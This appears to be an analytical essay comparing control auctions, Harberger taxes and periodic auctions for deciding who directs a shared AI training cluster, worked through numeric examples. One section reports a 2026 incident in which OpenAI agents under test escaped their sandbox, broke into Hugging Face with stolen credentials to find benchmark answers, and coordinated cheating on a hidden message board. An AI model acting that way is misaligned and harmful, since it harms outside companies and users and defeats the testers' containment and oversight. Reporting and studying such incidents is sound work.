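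Suppose an enterprise has 100 million units trading at $500 each, for a total market value of $50 billion. One bidder has plan A, which would raise the price to $650 and cost $5 billion. Another has plan B, which would raise the price to $700 and cost $12.5 billion. The bidders pay these costs themselves. If they spent the enterprise's money instead, the final price would be lower.

Plan A adds $15 billion of market value and plan B adds $20 billion. After costs, A produces a surplus of $10 billion and B a surplus of $7.5 billion. A is therefore the better plan, although B leads to the higher price.

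Anyone may trigger an auction at any time by making a bid and posting the required deposits. They don't need to own any units. The auction stays open for a fixed period, and each bid has three parts:

- The value claim, *S*, is the price per unit that the bidder promises to reach.
- The surplus claim, *R*, is the amount of the added value that the bidder wants for itself, on top of any gain on units it already owns.
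- The existing stake, *b*, is the fraction of all units that the bidder owns when it bids.

With a starting price *P* and *q* units in total, the bid's score is

(1 − *b*)(*S* − *P*)*q* − *R*.

A bid's score is the part of the promised gain that would go to everyone except the bidder. The highest score wins, and bidders can raise their offers until only one bidder is left.

Plan B's bidder can offer the other holders at most $7.5 billion, which would leave it just recovering its costs. Plan A's bidder could offer up to $10 billion but needs only slightly more than $7.5 billion to win. Ignoring that small difference, its surplus claim is the other $7.5 billion of added value, which covers its $5 billion cost and leaves a $2.5 billion profit. As in the second-price auctions discussed earlier, the runner-up's highest possible offer determines how much the winner can keep.

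The winner collects its surplus claim by buying units at the old price. The fraction it buys is

*f* = *R* / ((*S* − *P*)*q*),

which is one half here. The DAO's code makes every other holder sell half of their units at $500, for $25 billion in total. If the price reaches $650, the winner gains $7.5 billion on the 50 million units it bought, and the other holders gain $7.5 billion on the 50 million they kept.

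Strnad makes the sale compulsory to avoid a problem that the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described in corporate takeovers. Holders who believe that a plan will raise the price to $650 have no reason to sell for less. If everyone waits, the bidder can't buy units cheaply enough to recover its $5 billion, and nobody carries out the plan. The compulsory sale lets the bidder recover its costs, while competition limits how much more it can take.

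A bidder gains no advantage from an existing stake if it reports the stake honestly. If plan A's bidder already owned 10 percent of the units, it would buy another 40 percent and again end up with half. If it owned 60 percent, it would have to offer to sell 10 million units at $500 each to leave the other holders their $7.5 billion.

The DAO can also cap the winner's final share, so that enough units stay in circulation for the market to work. But a cap can exclude costly plans. Plan B's bidder must own at least 62.5 percent of the units to recover $12.5 billion from a $20 billion gain. With a cap of 60 percent, that bidder couldn't bid, and an unopposed plan A bidder could take the full 60 percent. The other holders would then get $6 billion instead of $7.5 billion.

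Owning half of the units leaves the winner just short of a majority, so the code creates extra votes for it. A winner with a final share of *d* needs *q* − 2*dq* + 1 extra votes, which is one vote in this case but just over 60 million for a winner with only 20 percent of the units. These extra votes are empty votes, and Strnad relies on deposits to keep the winner from abusing them. They guarantee only a simple majority, so if a decision requires two thirds, the winner needs other holders' support unless the DAO grants it more votes.

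### What the winner puts at risk

Every bidder posts three cash deposits and gets them back if it loses the auction. The purchase deposit pays for the units that the winner must buy, so it is *fqP*, or $25 billion for plan A. The value deposit backs the promised price. It must be slightly more than the gain promised to the other holders,

(1 − *d*)(*S* − *P*)*q*,

which is about $7.5 billion.

The surety deposit protects against a controller that destroys value, for example because it has bet on a fall in the price. It equals

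(1 − *γ*)*Pq* − value deposit,

or zero if this is negative. The designer chooses *γ*. At the strictest setting Strnad discusses, *γ* = 0, the value and surety deposits together equal the enterprise's starting value, so the surety deposit is $42.5 billion. At *γ* = 0.5 it would be $17.5 billion. The strictest setting requires $75 billion in cash to bid for control of a $50 billion enterprise, and few bidders could raise that much. The code also locks up all of the winner's units while it is in control.

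If control ends at a price *X* between $500 and $650, the winner forfeits

(1 − *d*)(*S* − *X*)*q*

plus a small penalty. At $550 this comes to $5 billion, or $100 for each of the 50 million units that the other holders kept. Below $500 the winner loses the whole value deposit. It starts to lose the surety deposit only when the fall in the enterprise's total value exceeds the value deposit. The table applies these rules on the assumption that the winner spends the full $5 billion on its plan and nobody bids to replace it.

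| Final price | Value deposit lost | Surety deposit lost | Winner's profit or loss | Other holders' gain, including forfeited deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $650 | none | none | +$2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $550 | $5 billion | none | −$7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $450 | $7.5 billion | none | −$15 billion | $5 billion |
| $350 | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | −$27.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
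| $0 | $7.5 billion | $42.5 billion | −$80 billion | $25 billion |

If the final price is between $500 and $650, the other holders get what the winner promised whether or not the plan succeeds, and the winner bears the whole shortfall. If the price ends at $550 instead of $650, for example, the enterprise is worth $10 billion less and the winner is $10 billion worse off, although it owns only half of the units. The winner therefore has an incentive to make every improvement that costs less than it adds to the enterprise's market value, whereas a holder under a Harberger tax loses part of the benefit to the fee. The incentive is weaker above $650, because the winner then gains only on its own units.

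Strnad writes that if a controller destroys value, the deposits leave the other holders at least as well off as if the plan had succeeded. The formulas fall short of this at any price between $350 and $500. At $450 the holders' total gain is $5 billion, and at $425 it is $3.75 billion, half of what the winner promised. The holders still do better than if they had kept the enterprise at its old value. Doubling the value deposit to $15 billion, and forfeiting all of it at any price below $500, would fix the shortfall. Strnad allows for a larger deposit of this kind, mainly to deter controllers from destroying value.

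### Why exaggerating doesn't pay

Claiming a higher value makes a bid look better, so plan A's bidder might be tempted to claim $700 when it can reach only $650. The claimed added value would rise to $20 billion, and the bidder could then offer the other holders the same $7.5 billion while taking 62.5 percent of the units instead of half.

When the price stops at $650, the bidder's larger holding has gained about $9.4 billion. But the bidder must cover the $50 shortfall on each of the other 37.5 million units, which costs about $1.9 billion. After $5 billion in expenses, it is left with $2.5 billion, the same as it would have earned by telling the truth.

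A deposit that only makes up the shortfall therefore leaves the bidder indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. Strnad proves that bidders will avoid overclaiming if and only if they forfeit more than the shortfall at every possible outcome. Exaggerating costs them only the amount above the shortfall, which is tiny in his standard version, so their incentive to be honest is also tiny. A 10 percent surcharge on the shortfall would cost plan A's bidder about $190 million in this case.

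A bidder also does worse by claiming too low a price. If plan A's bidder claimed $600, it would still need a third of the units to recover its costs. It could offer the others at most two thirds of a $10 billion gain, or about $6.7 billion, and would lose to plan B. For any given score, a bidder earns most by choosing the plan with the largest surplus and claiming the price it expects that plan to reach.

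The proof assumes that each bidder knows what its own plan will achieve, that bidders agree on what the enterprise is worth as it stands, and that only business plans move the price. The last assumption matters most. Suppose that under plan A, luck will leave the price at either $550 or $750, with equal probability. A bidder that claims the average, $650, and takes half of the units will make $7.5 billion if the price is high and lose $7.5 billion if it is low. Its expected profit is zero instead of $2.5 billion, because it must compensate the other holders when the price is low, but they keep their share of the gains when it is high.

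Strnad recognises that, because of uncertainty, the winner can expect to lose money on the deposits. He suggests reducing them according to how much the price tends to fluctuate, though a new plan may change how much it fluctuates.

His formulas also imply that uncertainty can make exaggeration profitable. The same bidder could claim $750 and take 70 percent of the units, if the cap allowed it. The other holders would get $7.5 billion at either final price, and the bidder would take the full gain or loss from the uncertain price. Its expected profit would return to $2.5 billion, before subtracting the extra penalty. A small penalty wouldn't outweigh that gain, so the truthful-claim result doesn't hold under the standard deposit when the final price is uncertain.

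Bidders who already own units may also have a reason to misstate their surplus claims. Suppose plan B's bidder owns 10 percent of the units and pushes the bidding to $9 billion before dropping out. Plan A's bidder would then take 40 percent of everyone's units instead of 50 percent, and plan B's bidder would gain an extra $150 million on the units it kept. But if plan A's bidder dropped out first, plan B's bidder would have to carry out its plan at a loss of $1.5 billion. Strnad expects this temptation to be greatest when there are few bidders, who might also agree not to compete.

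### When control ends, and what a challenger changes

A controller loses control once its plan succeeds. Strnad suggests counting a plan as successful when the price averages at least the value claim for 30 days, including 10 consecutive days at or above it. The code then removes the extra votes and returns the deposits and the locked units, and the DAO goes back to its usual way of making decisions, normally voting. The former controller has to win another auction to continue, unless it owns a majority of the units.

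Control also has a time limit. When it expires, the code starts a new auction, and the DAO returns to voting if nobody bids. A controller may give up control early, in which case the code settles the controller's deposits at the current market price.

Otherwise, the controller can lose control only to a challenger, who may trigger a new auction at any time. The rules include no protected period like the one Posner and Weyl offer under their tax, so a challenge could come the day after the controller takes over.

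Suppose plan A's controller has spent $3 billion and the price has risen to $580. The controller could raise the price to $650 by spending another $2 billion, so in a new auction it could offer the other holders at most $5 billion. A challenger believes it can raise the price to $680 by spending $3 billion. This would add $10 billion in value, leaving a surplus of $7 billion after the spending, so the challenger can outbid the controller by offering slightly more than $5 billion. The challenger wins and buys about half of the other holders' units at $580.

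The outgoing controller gets its surety deposit back. It also gets back the whole value deposit, because the challenger has promised a price at least as high as the $650 the controller had claimed. Strnad reasons that losing control takes away the controller's chance to keep its promise, and that its work may have helped make the challenger's higher claim possible.

If the challenger had won with a claim of only $620, the outgoing controller would have forfeited $1.5 billion, or $30 for each of the 50 million units held by others after the first auction. That money would go to the people who held those units then, even if they had since sold them. If it went to the current holders instead, buyers would pay extra for units in the hope of receiving forfeited deposits, and the price would no longer measure the value of the enterprise alone.

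Different rules apply if the price has fallen below $500 when the challenge comes. If the winning claim is $600, the outgoing controller would forfeit $2.5 billion of its value deposit and recover its surety deposit. If the winning claim is below $500, it would lose the whole value deposit and perhaps some of the surety deposit. The settlement is the same if the controller wins the new auction itself, so it can avoid a loss by promising $650 again, but it must post new deposits to back that promise.

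If a challenger replaces the controller, the original holders can gain less than the first controller promised them. In the $680 case, their 50 million units gain $4 billion as the price rises from $500 to $580. The challenger then buys half of those units at $580, and the holders' remaining half gains another $2.5 billion. The holders gain $6.5 billion in total instead of the promised $7.5 billion, even though the enterprise is worth more than it would have been under plan A. The code has also refunded the first controller's value deposit.

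If the outgoing controller must sell half of its own units at $580 like everyone else, it makes a profit of $3.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion if it had stayed. A controller that has already created value may therefore have little to fear from a more capable successor, as long as the market price reflects what it has done so far.

### A dispute the auction might have settled

Rook, a DAO whose software helps people avoid fees on the Ethereum blockchain, shows what can happen when holders and managers disagree about an enterprise's future. By early 2023 its tokens gave holders only a vote. The tokens traded at about $16, and holders complained that each would be worth far more if it were an equal claim on the DAO's treasury.

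Gilbert's *Ethereum Project Rook is About to be Splintered* describes a co-founder's proposal to give the founders and core team control of about 75 percent of the assets. Token holders protested that the managers were trying to take the treasury for themselves. After weeks of debate, the two sides agreed that about 57 percent would go to a separate organisation for the token holders. The team would keep the rest, about $20 million, enough for a year's expenses. CoinDesk (2023) later reported that holders had 90 days to exchange their tokens for a share of around $25 million.

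Under Strnad's auction, anyone could have bid with a plan only to close the DAO and distribute its treasury. This plan is cheap to carry out and easy to copy, so competition among bidders would probably have left almost all of the gain to the token holders. The managers could have kept control by outbidding the liquidators if they could persuade someone to finance their plan. If they couldn't, they would have received their share of the treasury as token holders and could have started again elsewhere.

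This would have replaced the bargaining with a test of whether the project was worth more than its treasury. The outside holders may not have received more money, since that depends on how many tokens the managers owned. Rook is a favourable case for an auction because its treasury provided a fairly clear minimum value. A bidder with an untried plan would find it harder to show investors what control was worth.

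No DAO is known to have adopted the mechanism. Strnad (2025) still presents it as a proposal in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, although he reports that developers have built tools for another market-based method, in which a DAO bases decisions on prediction market prices. The case for the auction therefore rests on proofs and hypothetical examples, and Strnad does not claim that it is the best possible design.

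DAOs that were attacked have chosen simpler defences. In July 2024, attackers used votes from purchased tokens to push through a proposal at Compound, a lending service. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that 82 percent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, which left opponents little time to respond. Compound's token holders later voted to give someone the power to veto such proposals.

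In November 2023, attackers twice tried to seize the assets of Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management DAO, by buying votes. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the DAO then handed control to a group of former contributors who must approve transactions jointly. Both DAOs chose to rely on trusted people. Strnad wanted DAOs to be able to manage without them, but a veto is much easier to set up than an auction with billions of dollars in deposits.

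### The condition on the market price

Strnad restricts his claims to what he calls economic DAOs, whose tokens trade publicly at a price that reflects the enterprise's inherent value. He needs this condition because the auction compares plans only by what they add to the token price and what they cost the bidder. He calls the difference "social surplus", but it measures the benefit to society only if the token price captures the enterprise's whole value.

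A charity or an environmental fund could also meet the condition if people would pay more for its tokens when it did better work. If token holders care enough about making decisions democratically, abolishing that process would lower the token price, which would put a bidder who wanted to abolish it at a disadvantage.

Many existing DAOs may fail the test because an associated company often earns much of the money and token holders have no right to it, according to Galaxy, a digital-asset investment firm. The owners of a shared cluster would have to create publicly traded units before they could use the auction in this form. The price of those units would have to reflect whatever the partner governments valued about the cluster and any external harm its models might cause.

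## Who would direct the cluster, and how often would control change?

We assume here that both mechanisms work under the conditions their designers set: the cluster's units trade at a price that reflects its value, every serious bidder can raise the money, and outgoing controllers leave the cluster intact. We work out who would win control and for how long, and compare the results with two simpler rules. Under permanent ownership, the incumbent keeps control until it agrees to sell. Under a plain periodic auction, which Posner and Weyl call the "Vickrey Commons", control returns to the partners at the end of each term and the highest bidder wins the next term.

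### Three years of challengers

In this example, the incumbent again values a year of control at $6 billion, and the partners charge a 40 percent fee. One new challenger arrives each year, and it is equally likely to value control at any amount between zero and $10 billion. The three that arrive happen to value it at $8 billion, $7.5 billion and $7 billion.

In the first year, the price formula given earlier leads the incumbent to declare its true value of $6 billion, and the challenger who values control at $8 billion buys it. In the second year, the new controller declares only $7 billion, because the 40 percent fee makes declaring its full value too expensive when there is only a 20 percent chance that a challenger values control more. The $7.5 billion challenger then buys control for $7 billion, even though it values control less than the seller does. It declares $6.75 billion and loses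 control to the $7 billion challenger in the third year.

The table shows, in billions of dollars, what the same arrivals would produce under other rules. The last column assumes that each handover leaves the cluster idle for a month, which costs the buyer $0.8 billion.

| Rule | Value of control to the controller in each year | Three-year total | Total after handover costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ownership | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 18 |
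| Annual auction | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 23.2 |
| Harberger tax at 40% | 8, 7.5, 7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| Harberger tax at 20% | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 23.2 |
| Control auction | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 23.2 |

The permanent owner asks $8 billion, a price at which even the best challenger would gain nothing by buying, so the owner keeps control for all three years. The control auction matches the annual auction only if the price of the cluster's units reflects each organisation's value.

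Under the 40 percent tax, handover costs stop only the last of the pointless transfers. Because a sale has become less likely, the $8 billion controller lowers its price to $6.6 billion. The second challenger still buys, since control is worth $6.7 billion to it even after the idle month.

These sums treat each year separately, although a buyer would also pay something to be the incumbent next year. Weyl and Zhang's full model includes that extra value, and the dividing line does not change. With these challengers and a 40 percent fee, a holder that values control at $6 billion still asks for its true value, and holders with higher values tend to ask for too little. Their model also assumes that an owner who sells leaves the market for good, whereas a displaced controller of a shared cluster would still be a partner. In the third year, the $8 billion organisation could outbid the $7 billion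 challenger and regain control, so the mistake might last only a year, but correcting it would require another handover.

### The right fee for one holder is wrong for the next

The fee rate at which a holder would declare its true value equals its chance of meeting a challenger who values the cluster more. That rate is 40 percent for a holder who values the cluster at $6 billion, 20 percent for one who values it at $8 billion, and zero for one whose valuation no challenger can exceed. A 20 percent fee would have prevented both bad transfers. But it would also have led the original incumbent to declare $7 billion, so a challenger who valued the cluster at $6.5 billion would not have bought it.

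High fees do the most damage once good controllers are in place. If valuations never changed and a new challenger arrived every year for decades, control would change hands about once every four years under a 40 percent fee. The average controller would value control at $8.8 billion, and slightly more than half of all transfers would go to someone who valued it less than the previous controller. Under a 20 percent fee, control would change hands about every eight years, and the average valuation would be $9.4 billion. With fixed valuations, a low fee is always better in the long run, because the best candidate eventually arrives and should then keep control. A higher fee is worthwhile only if valuations shift, as they would when one partner finishes a project and another starts one.

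In Weyl and Zhang's simulations, valuations shift. Owners who value assets most begin to lose them to people who value them less at a fee of about 5 percent a year, and the effect becomes pronounced near 15 percent. A fee of about 7 percent was best for allocation alone, but it achieved only a little over 70 percent of the possible gain.

A sliding scale of charges could in principle lead every holder to declare its true valuation. For each extra dollar of declared price, the partners would charge a dollar times the chance of a sale at that price, which comes to 40 cents at $6 billion and 20 cents at $8 billion. But they don't know how the challengers' valuations are spread, which they would need to know to set the scale. Weyl and Zhang prefer a flat rate partly because an administrator can adjust it after seeing how often assets change hands.

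The number of challengers matters too. If several arrive at once, Weyl and Zhang would auction the asset among them, with the declared price as the minimum bid. That price affects what the holder receives only when exactly one challenger beats it, since the challengers' own bids set the price when several do. With *n* challengers, the honest rate becomes

*n*·*F*(*v*)^(*n*−1)·(1 − *F*(*v*)).

For the $6 billion incumbent, this is 40 percent with one challenger, 48 percent with two, 26 percent with five and 4 percent with ten. With many challengers, competition means the fee is hardly needed. A frontier cluster would probably attract only a few serious challengers, so the partners couldn't rely on competition to replace the fee.

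### Who is paid, and what stands idle

| Rule | When control ends | Who receives the money | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ownership | When the holder agrees to sell | The holder | Whatever the holder chooses not to use |
| Annual auction | Each year, unless the controller wins again | All the partners | Handovers, and the last months of a term |
| Harberger tax | When someone pays the declared price | The outgoing controller gets the price and the partners get the fee | Handovers, at any time |
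| Control auction | On success, at the time limit, on resignation or after a better bid | The winner and the other unit holders share the rise in value | Handovers, at any time |

The partners may care as much about the payments as about who wins. In the first year of the example, the annual auction brings them the runner-up's bid of $6 billion, and the outgoing incumbent gets nothing. Under the Harberger tax, the incumbent collects $6 billion from the challenger and pays $2.4 billion of it to the partners. A member that expects to lose control at some point might therefore accept the tax more readily than the auction.

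Strnad argued in 2025 that neither large token holders nor founders can secure lasting control while anyone may start a control auction. A government that founded a shared cluster could therefore lose control of it to a newcomer with a better offer, even if the government owned most of the units.

Permanent ownership avoids handovers, but it lets a holder keep others out without using the machine. Milgrom and colleagues warn that companies may hoard radio spectrum to block competitors or to charge future innovators for access. An annual fee on the declared price makes hoarding more expensive. A hoarder who declared $10 billion to rule out a sale would pay $4 billion a year at a 40 percent fee, but only $250 million at 2.5 percent. A large laboratory might be willing to pay the smaller amount to hold back a rival.

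The Colossus sites show that a permanent owner doesn't always leave spare capacity idle. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX rented the site out after having trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting it to its other data centres. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, which describes the deal as a way to earn money from unused computing capacity. Rental can therefore solve much of the idleness problem without either mechanism, as long as the owner wants the money more than it wants to keep a competitor out.

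### Half-finished runs

Unlike in the cases so far, the value of control during a training run depends on when a challenger arrives. Suppose a nine-month run will produce a model worth $9 billion to the controller, and that a half-trained model is worth nothing to anyone else. At the start, the controller needs nine more months to get the $9 billion, so each month is worth $1 billion to it. With three months left, it needs only those three, so each is worth $3 billion. A challenger that would start its own run values those months far less, at most about $0.8 billion each if it values a full year at $10 billion.

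A transfer late in a run would therefore almost always be a mistake, and the honest fee would be close to zero. The controller loses this advantage when the run ends, and the honest fee rises sharply.

Suppose a year of control is worth $6 billion to the incumbent when the run begins, $10 billion halfway through, $14 billion near the end and $3 billion afterwards. With a constant 40 percent fee, the incumbent would declare prices of $6 billion, $8 billion, $10 billion and $4.5 billion at those stages. A challenger that valued control at $9 billion would not pay the $10 billion price near the end. Halfway through, however, it could buy control for $8 billion and abandon the run, even though the work already done had made control worth $10 billion to the incumbent.

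The old controller might still finish its training run, because control is separate from computing hours and the new controller could rent it enough time. But the new controller would know how badly the old one needed those hours and could demand most of the model's value in return, creating a new holdout problem in place of the one the forced sale removed.

A control auction protects unfinished work better than self-assessed prices do. The unit price already includes the value traders expect from the current run, so a challenger that plans to abandon the run must first make up for that lost value. The incumbent also needs to recover only the costs of finishing the run.

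However, the rule that ends control on success could interrupt a training run. If traders became convinced in the fourth month that the model would be good, the unit price might reach the promised level. Under Strnad's suggested test, control could end 30 days later, with about four months of training left. The controller would then have to win another auction to finish the run, unless the partners had set a minimum term.

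Slow projects have the opposite problem. The time limit may arrive before the price has risen, and the controller must then bid again. Strnad considers capping the number of terms a controller can win unopposed, but worries that this would catch honest controllers whose projects take a long time to show their value.

### Challenges at any time or on fixed dates

Milgrom and colleagues prefer to let buyers act at any time. Their licences never expire, so no holder becomes a "lame duck" with too little time left to justify investment, and the declared prices provide a continuous record of what the licences are worth. They say that, at the same rate, foothold auctions, which take place every few years and compensate a losing incumbent, would slow turnover without improving investment incentives.

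Turnover is also slower under the foothold auction in the example. At 40 percent, an incumbent that values the cluster at $6 billion would bid $7.5 billion and face a 25 percent chance of losing it, compared with 40 percent under the self-assessed price. An incumbent that values it at $8 billion would bid $8.75 billion and face a 12.5 percent chance instead of 30 percent. Milgrom and colleagues count slower turnover as a drawback, but here it would have prevented both steps backwards. Most of the difference in turnover comes from the payment rule and would remain if the auctions took place more often.

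With an auction every January, a controller that wasn't sure of winning again would have to start a nine-month run by the end of March. If the run finished in September, the controller would have three months left for small jobs. Fixed dates would at least let everyone plan around the handover. A challenger would have to wait six months on average, or up to three years under the timetable that Milgrom and colleagues suggested for spectrum. A three-year wait would matter more for chips than for spectrum, which doesn't wear out, because chips would lose more than half their value in that time at recent rates of improvement.

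*am-AMM* (2024) describes an auction for the right to manage a pool of digital assets and collect its trading fees. Anyone may outbid the manager at any time by offering more rent per block, the unit in which a blockchain records transactions. But the rules fix the manager of each block *K* blocks in advance, which gives people with assets in the pool time to withdraw them. On a cluster, the notice period could last until the current training run ends. The partners would have to record the end date before training began, or a controller facing a challenge could extend the run.

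Anthropic's deal with SpaceX already has a similar form, with a fixed initial term followed by 90 days' notice. Partners could protect the controller for the length of a training run and allow challenges at short notice after that. This is close to Posner and Weyl's declared holding period and seems the most suitable arrangement for a training cluster.

### Chips that lose value

At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimates, a chip should lose about 26 percent of its value in a year, or about 20 percent over a nine-month holding period. A shortage could keep second-hand prices higher for a while. Since the declared price can't fall during the holding period, a controller would either declare a lower price at the start or choose a shorter period.

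A yearly fee, even a low one, would also tilt the controller's spending towards hardware that soon becomes obsolete. Weyl and Zhang assume that improvements lose 15 percent of their value each year and that owners discount future benefits by 5 percent a year. Under their formula, a controller paying a 20 percent annual fee would keep 44 percent of the benefit of such an improvement. It would keep 54 percent of the benefit from chips, which lose value faster, but only 17 percent from a grid connection that never wore out. At a 2.5 percent fee, it would keep 92 percent for chips and 66 percent for the connection.

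Depreciation causes a different problem for the control auction, which measures success from the unit price on the day the auction begins. Computing hardware makes up about two thirds of a typical site's cost, or $34 billion of the $50 billion cluster. If that hardware lost 26 percent of its value in a year, the cluster's value would fall by almost $9 billion, or about $88 for each unit that started at $500. If the partners took the cluster's revenue out instead of buying new chips, even a competent controller could miss its target. The partners would need to lower the starting price to allow for expected depreciation. Otherwise bidders might stay away, and decisions would go back to a vote.

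### One price for the whole machine

Posner and Weyl use a painting in three panels to explain why some things need a joint price. Each panel is worth $1 million alone, but the set is worth $10 million to its owner. If the owner has to price the panels separately, Posner and Weyl put the safe price at $9 million or more each, because losing one panel ruins the set. At a total of $27 million or more, a buyer who would pay $11 million for all three is driven away, and the owner's tax is far too high. If the owner sets lower prices, someone who values the set at only $5 million might take it. A single price for the set avoids both errors.

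A cluster with three halls has the same problem. Suppose each hall is worth $1 billion a year on its own, because it can train only smaller models, while all three together are worth $6 billion. Losing one would leave the controller with $2 billion, so if the halls were priced separately, it would want at least $4 billion for each. That adds up to $12 billion, more than any challenger in the example would pay. With a single price for the cluster, the controller could declare $6 billion, and the whole cluster could change hands.

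If a controller sells the cluster only as a whole, a public institute that needs one hall for four months might be unable to afford it. Posner and Weyl expect owners to bundle only what they can't separate without great loss, because a fee below the chance of a sale gives owners a reason to welcome buyers. Controllers lose that reason if the fee is higher or if they want to exclude a rival. For goods that can partly replace each other, Posner and Weyl would allow a price list. In their example, the owner of two rare bottles of wine asks $15,000 for one but $120,000 for both. A controller could likewise offer one hall at a modest price and the whole cluster at a much higher one.

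The partners would also have to decide which sites belong in the bundle. SpaceX's trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites suggests that nearby data centres can be worth less together than their owner hoped. A second site with different chips may therefore need its own price. Milgrom and colleagues would let holders combine licences and let buyers split them again. A partnership could allow the same for whole sites but forbid breaking up a site during a run.

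### What the partners could check

These deductions lead to predictions that a governance body could test from its own records:

- Declared prices should rise during a training run and fall sharply when it ends. In the example, the price moves by half as much as the value. If it stays flat, the controller is either ignoring the price or holding something more valuable than the run.
- If control changes hands less often than the fee rate implies, the fee is too high for good allocation and controllers are probably understating their values. In the long-run example, a 40 percent fee produces 26 percent turnover. With one cluster and a handover every few years, the partners would need a decade or more of data to be confident.
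- Former controllers should often buy control back when the fee is too high. They should seldom do so under an annual auction, unless their plans have changed.
- Challenges should cluster just after runs finish if buyers can act at any time. With fixed dates, new runs should start soon after each auction, and large runs should be rare near the end of a term.
- Control should drift towards the members with the largest commercial return, even if all members are equally rich.

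The last prediction follows from the rental market. Any controller can rent out the hours, so control is worth at least the rent minus the running costs. A public institute that wants to train models for science has to value that work more than the rent it gives up. The rent can be very large. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from such rentals and that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine.

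SpaceX moved toward commercial work under ordinary ownership, so a similar shift on a shared cluster wouldn't by itself show that a tax or an auction had caused it. Before adopting either mechanism, the partners should record what share of the cluster's time goes to commercial work, then check whether that share grows faster afterwards.

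## Does the highest price identify the best controller when outsiders bear the risk?

When control can harm outsiders, the organisation that gains most from it is not necessarily the best controller. Suppose the incumbent values a year of control at $6 billion and exposes outsiders to $0.5 billion of expected harm, while a challenger values it at $7 billion and would expose them to $3 billion. Expected harm is a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so $3 billion might be a 1 percent chance of a $300 billion disaster. After subtracting expected harm to outsiders, a year of control is worth $5.5 billion under the incumbent and $4 billion under the challenger.

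With a 40 percent fee, the incumbent declares its true value of $6 billion and the challenger buys. Society is $1.5 billion worse off, even though neither party has misled anyone. Without the fee, the incumbent would have asked for $8 billion and kept control, so the monopoly markup that the fee is meant to remove would have incidentally protected outsiders.

The table extends the example to every challenger the incumbent might face, assuming each would cause $3 billion of harm. It compares the loss from the wrong party having control with and without the effect on outsiders.

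| Fee rate | Declared price | Expected loss, ignoring outsiders | Expected loss, counting outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 billion | $200 million | $12.5 million |
| 20% | $7 billion | $50 million | $112.5 million |
| 40% | $6 billion | none | $312.5 million |
| 60% | $5 billion | $50 million | $612.5 million |

A transfer now benefits society only if the challenger values control at more than $8.5 billion, the incumbent's $6 billion value plus the extra $2.5 billion of harm. To make the incumbent declare $8.5 billion, the partners would need a negative fee that pays the incumbent 10 percent of whatever price it names.

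Weyl and Zhang count only the gains of the holder and the buyer, so their result that the best fee is always above zero can fail when sales harm outsiders. Even a tiny fee makes things worse if each extra sale adds more harm than the holder's markup, as it does here ($2.5 billion against $2 billion).

If instead the incumbent were dangerous and the challengers careful, society would gain from any sale above $3.5 billion, and bringing the declared price down that far would take a 90 percent fee. External harm is therefore not a general argument for leaving incumbents in place. The partners can't tell from the price which situation they are in.

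An incumbent that cares about outsiders can block more harmful takeovers, but not all of them. If it counts the extra $2.5 billion of harm as its own loss, keeping control is worth $8.5 billion to it, and at a 40 percent fee it declares $7.25 billion. That price keeps out the $7 billion challenger but not one that values control at $8 billion, whose takeover would still cost society $0.5 billion. The incumbent's annual fee also rises from $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion, so it pays the partners an extra $500 million a year to protect outsiders, who contribute nothing.

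### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and that it had deliberately left off safeguards its public models have. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages and worked their way to a machine that did. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, then got in using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws.

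The evaluators METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the benchmark, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The inquiry did not evaluate OpenAI's safeguards.

Most of the immediate damage fell outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials for its services. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised its users to change their access tokens. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) reported that the intrusion reached another technology company, Modal Labs. A later technical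 report by OpenAI states that the activity did not affect OpenAI's customer data or the working of its products.

OpenAI tested these models under ordinary commercial arrangements, so the incident is no evidence about how a Harberger tax or a control auction would perform. But a shared cluster's controller would also have to decide how tightly to contain a test, and the price of control would again not account for most of the harm from a mistake.

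Precautions, however, do affect the price. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity". Suppose similar controls would cut the challenger's expected harm from $3 billion to $1 billion, but slow its work enough to reduce the value of control from $7 billion to $5.8 billion. The controls would leave society $0.8 billion better off. Yet the challenger would be willing to pay the incumbent's $6 billion price only if it planned to operate without them.

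### The auction's condition on the unit price

The control auction has the same weakness. In the earlier example, plan A produced a surplus of $10 billion after costs and plan B $7.5 billion. If plan A also exposes outsiders to $3 billion of expected harm and plan B to none, B is the better plan by $0.5 billion. Plan A still wins the auction, and its controller gets every deposit back if the unit price reaches $650.

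Strnad argued in 2025 that if an enterprise's token price accurately reflects what it is worth "to the token holders", the right decision is arguably the one that maximises that price, because the price can include moral and political values as well as profit. That is plausible for people who hold units or might buy them. But the price includes harm to everyone else only as far as holders care about it or expect to pay for it. A dangerous cluster could therefore meet Strnad's condition even if its models harmed hospitals.

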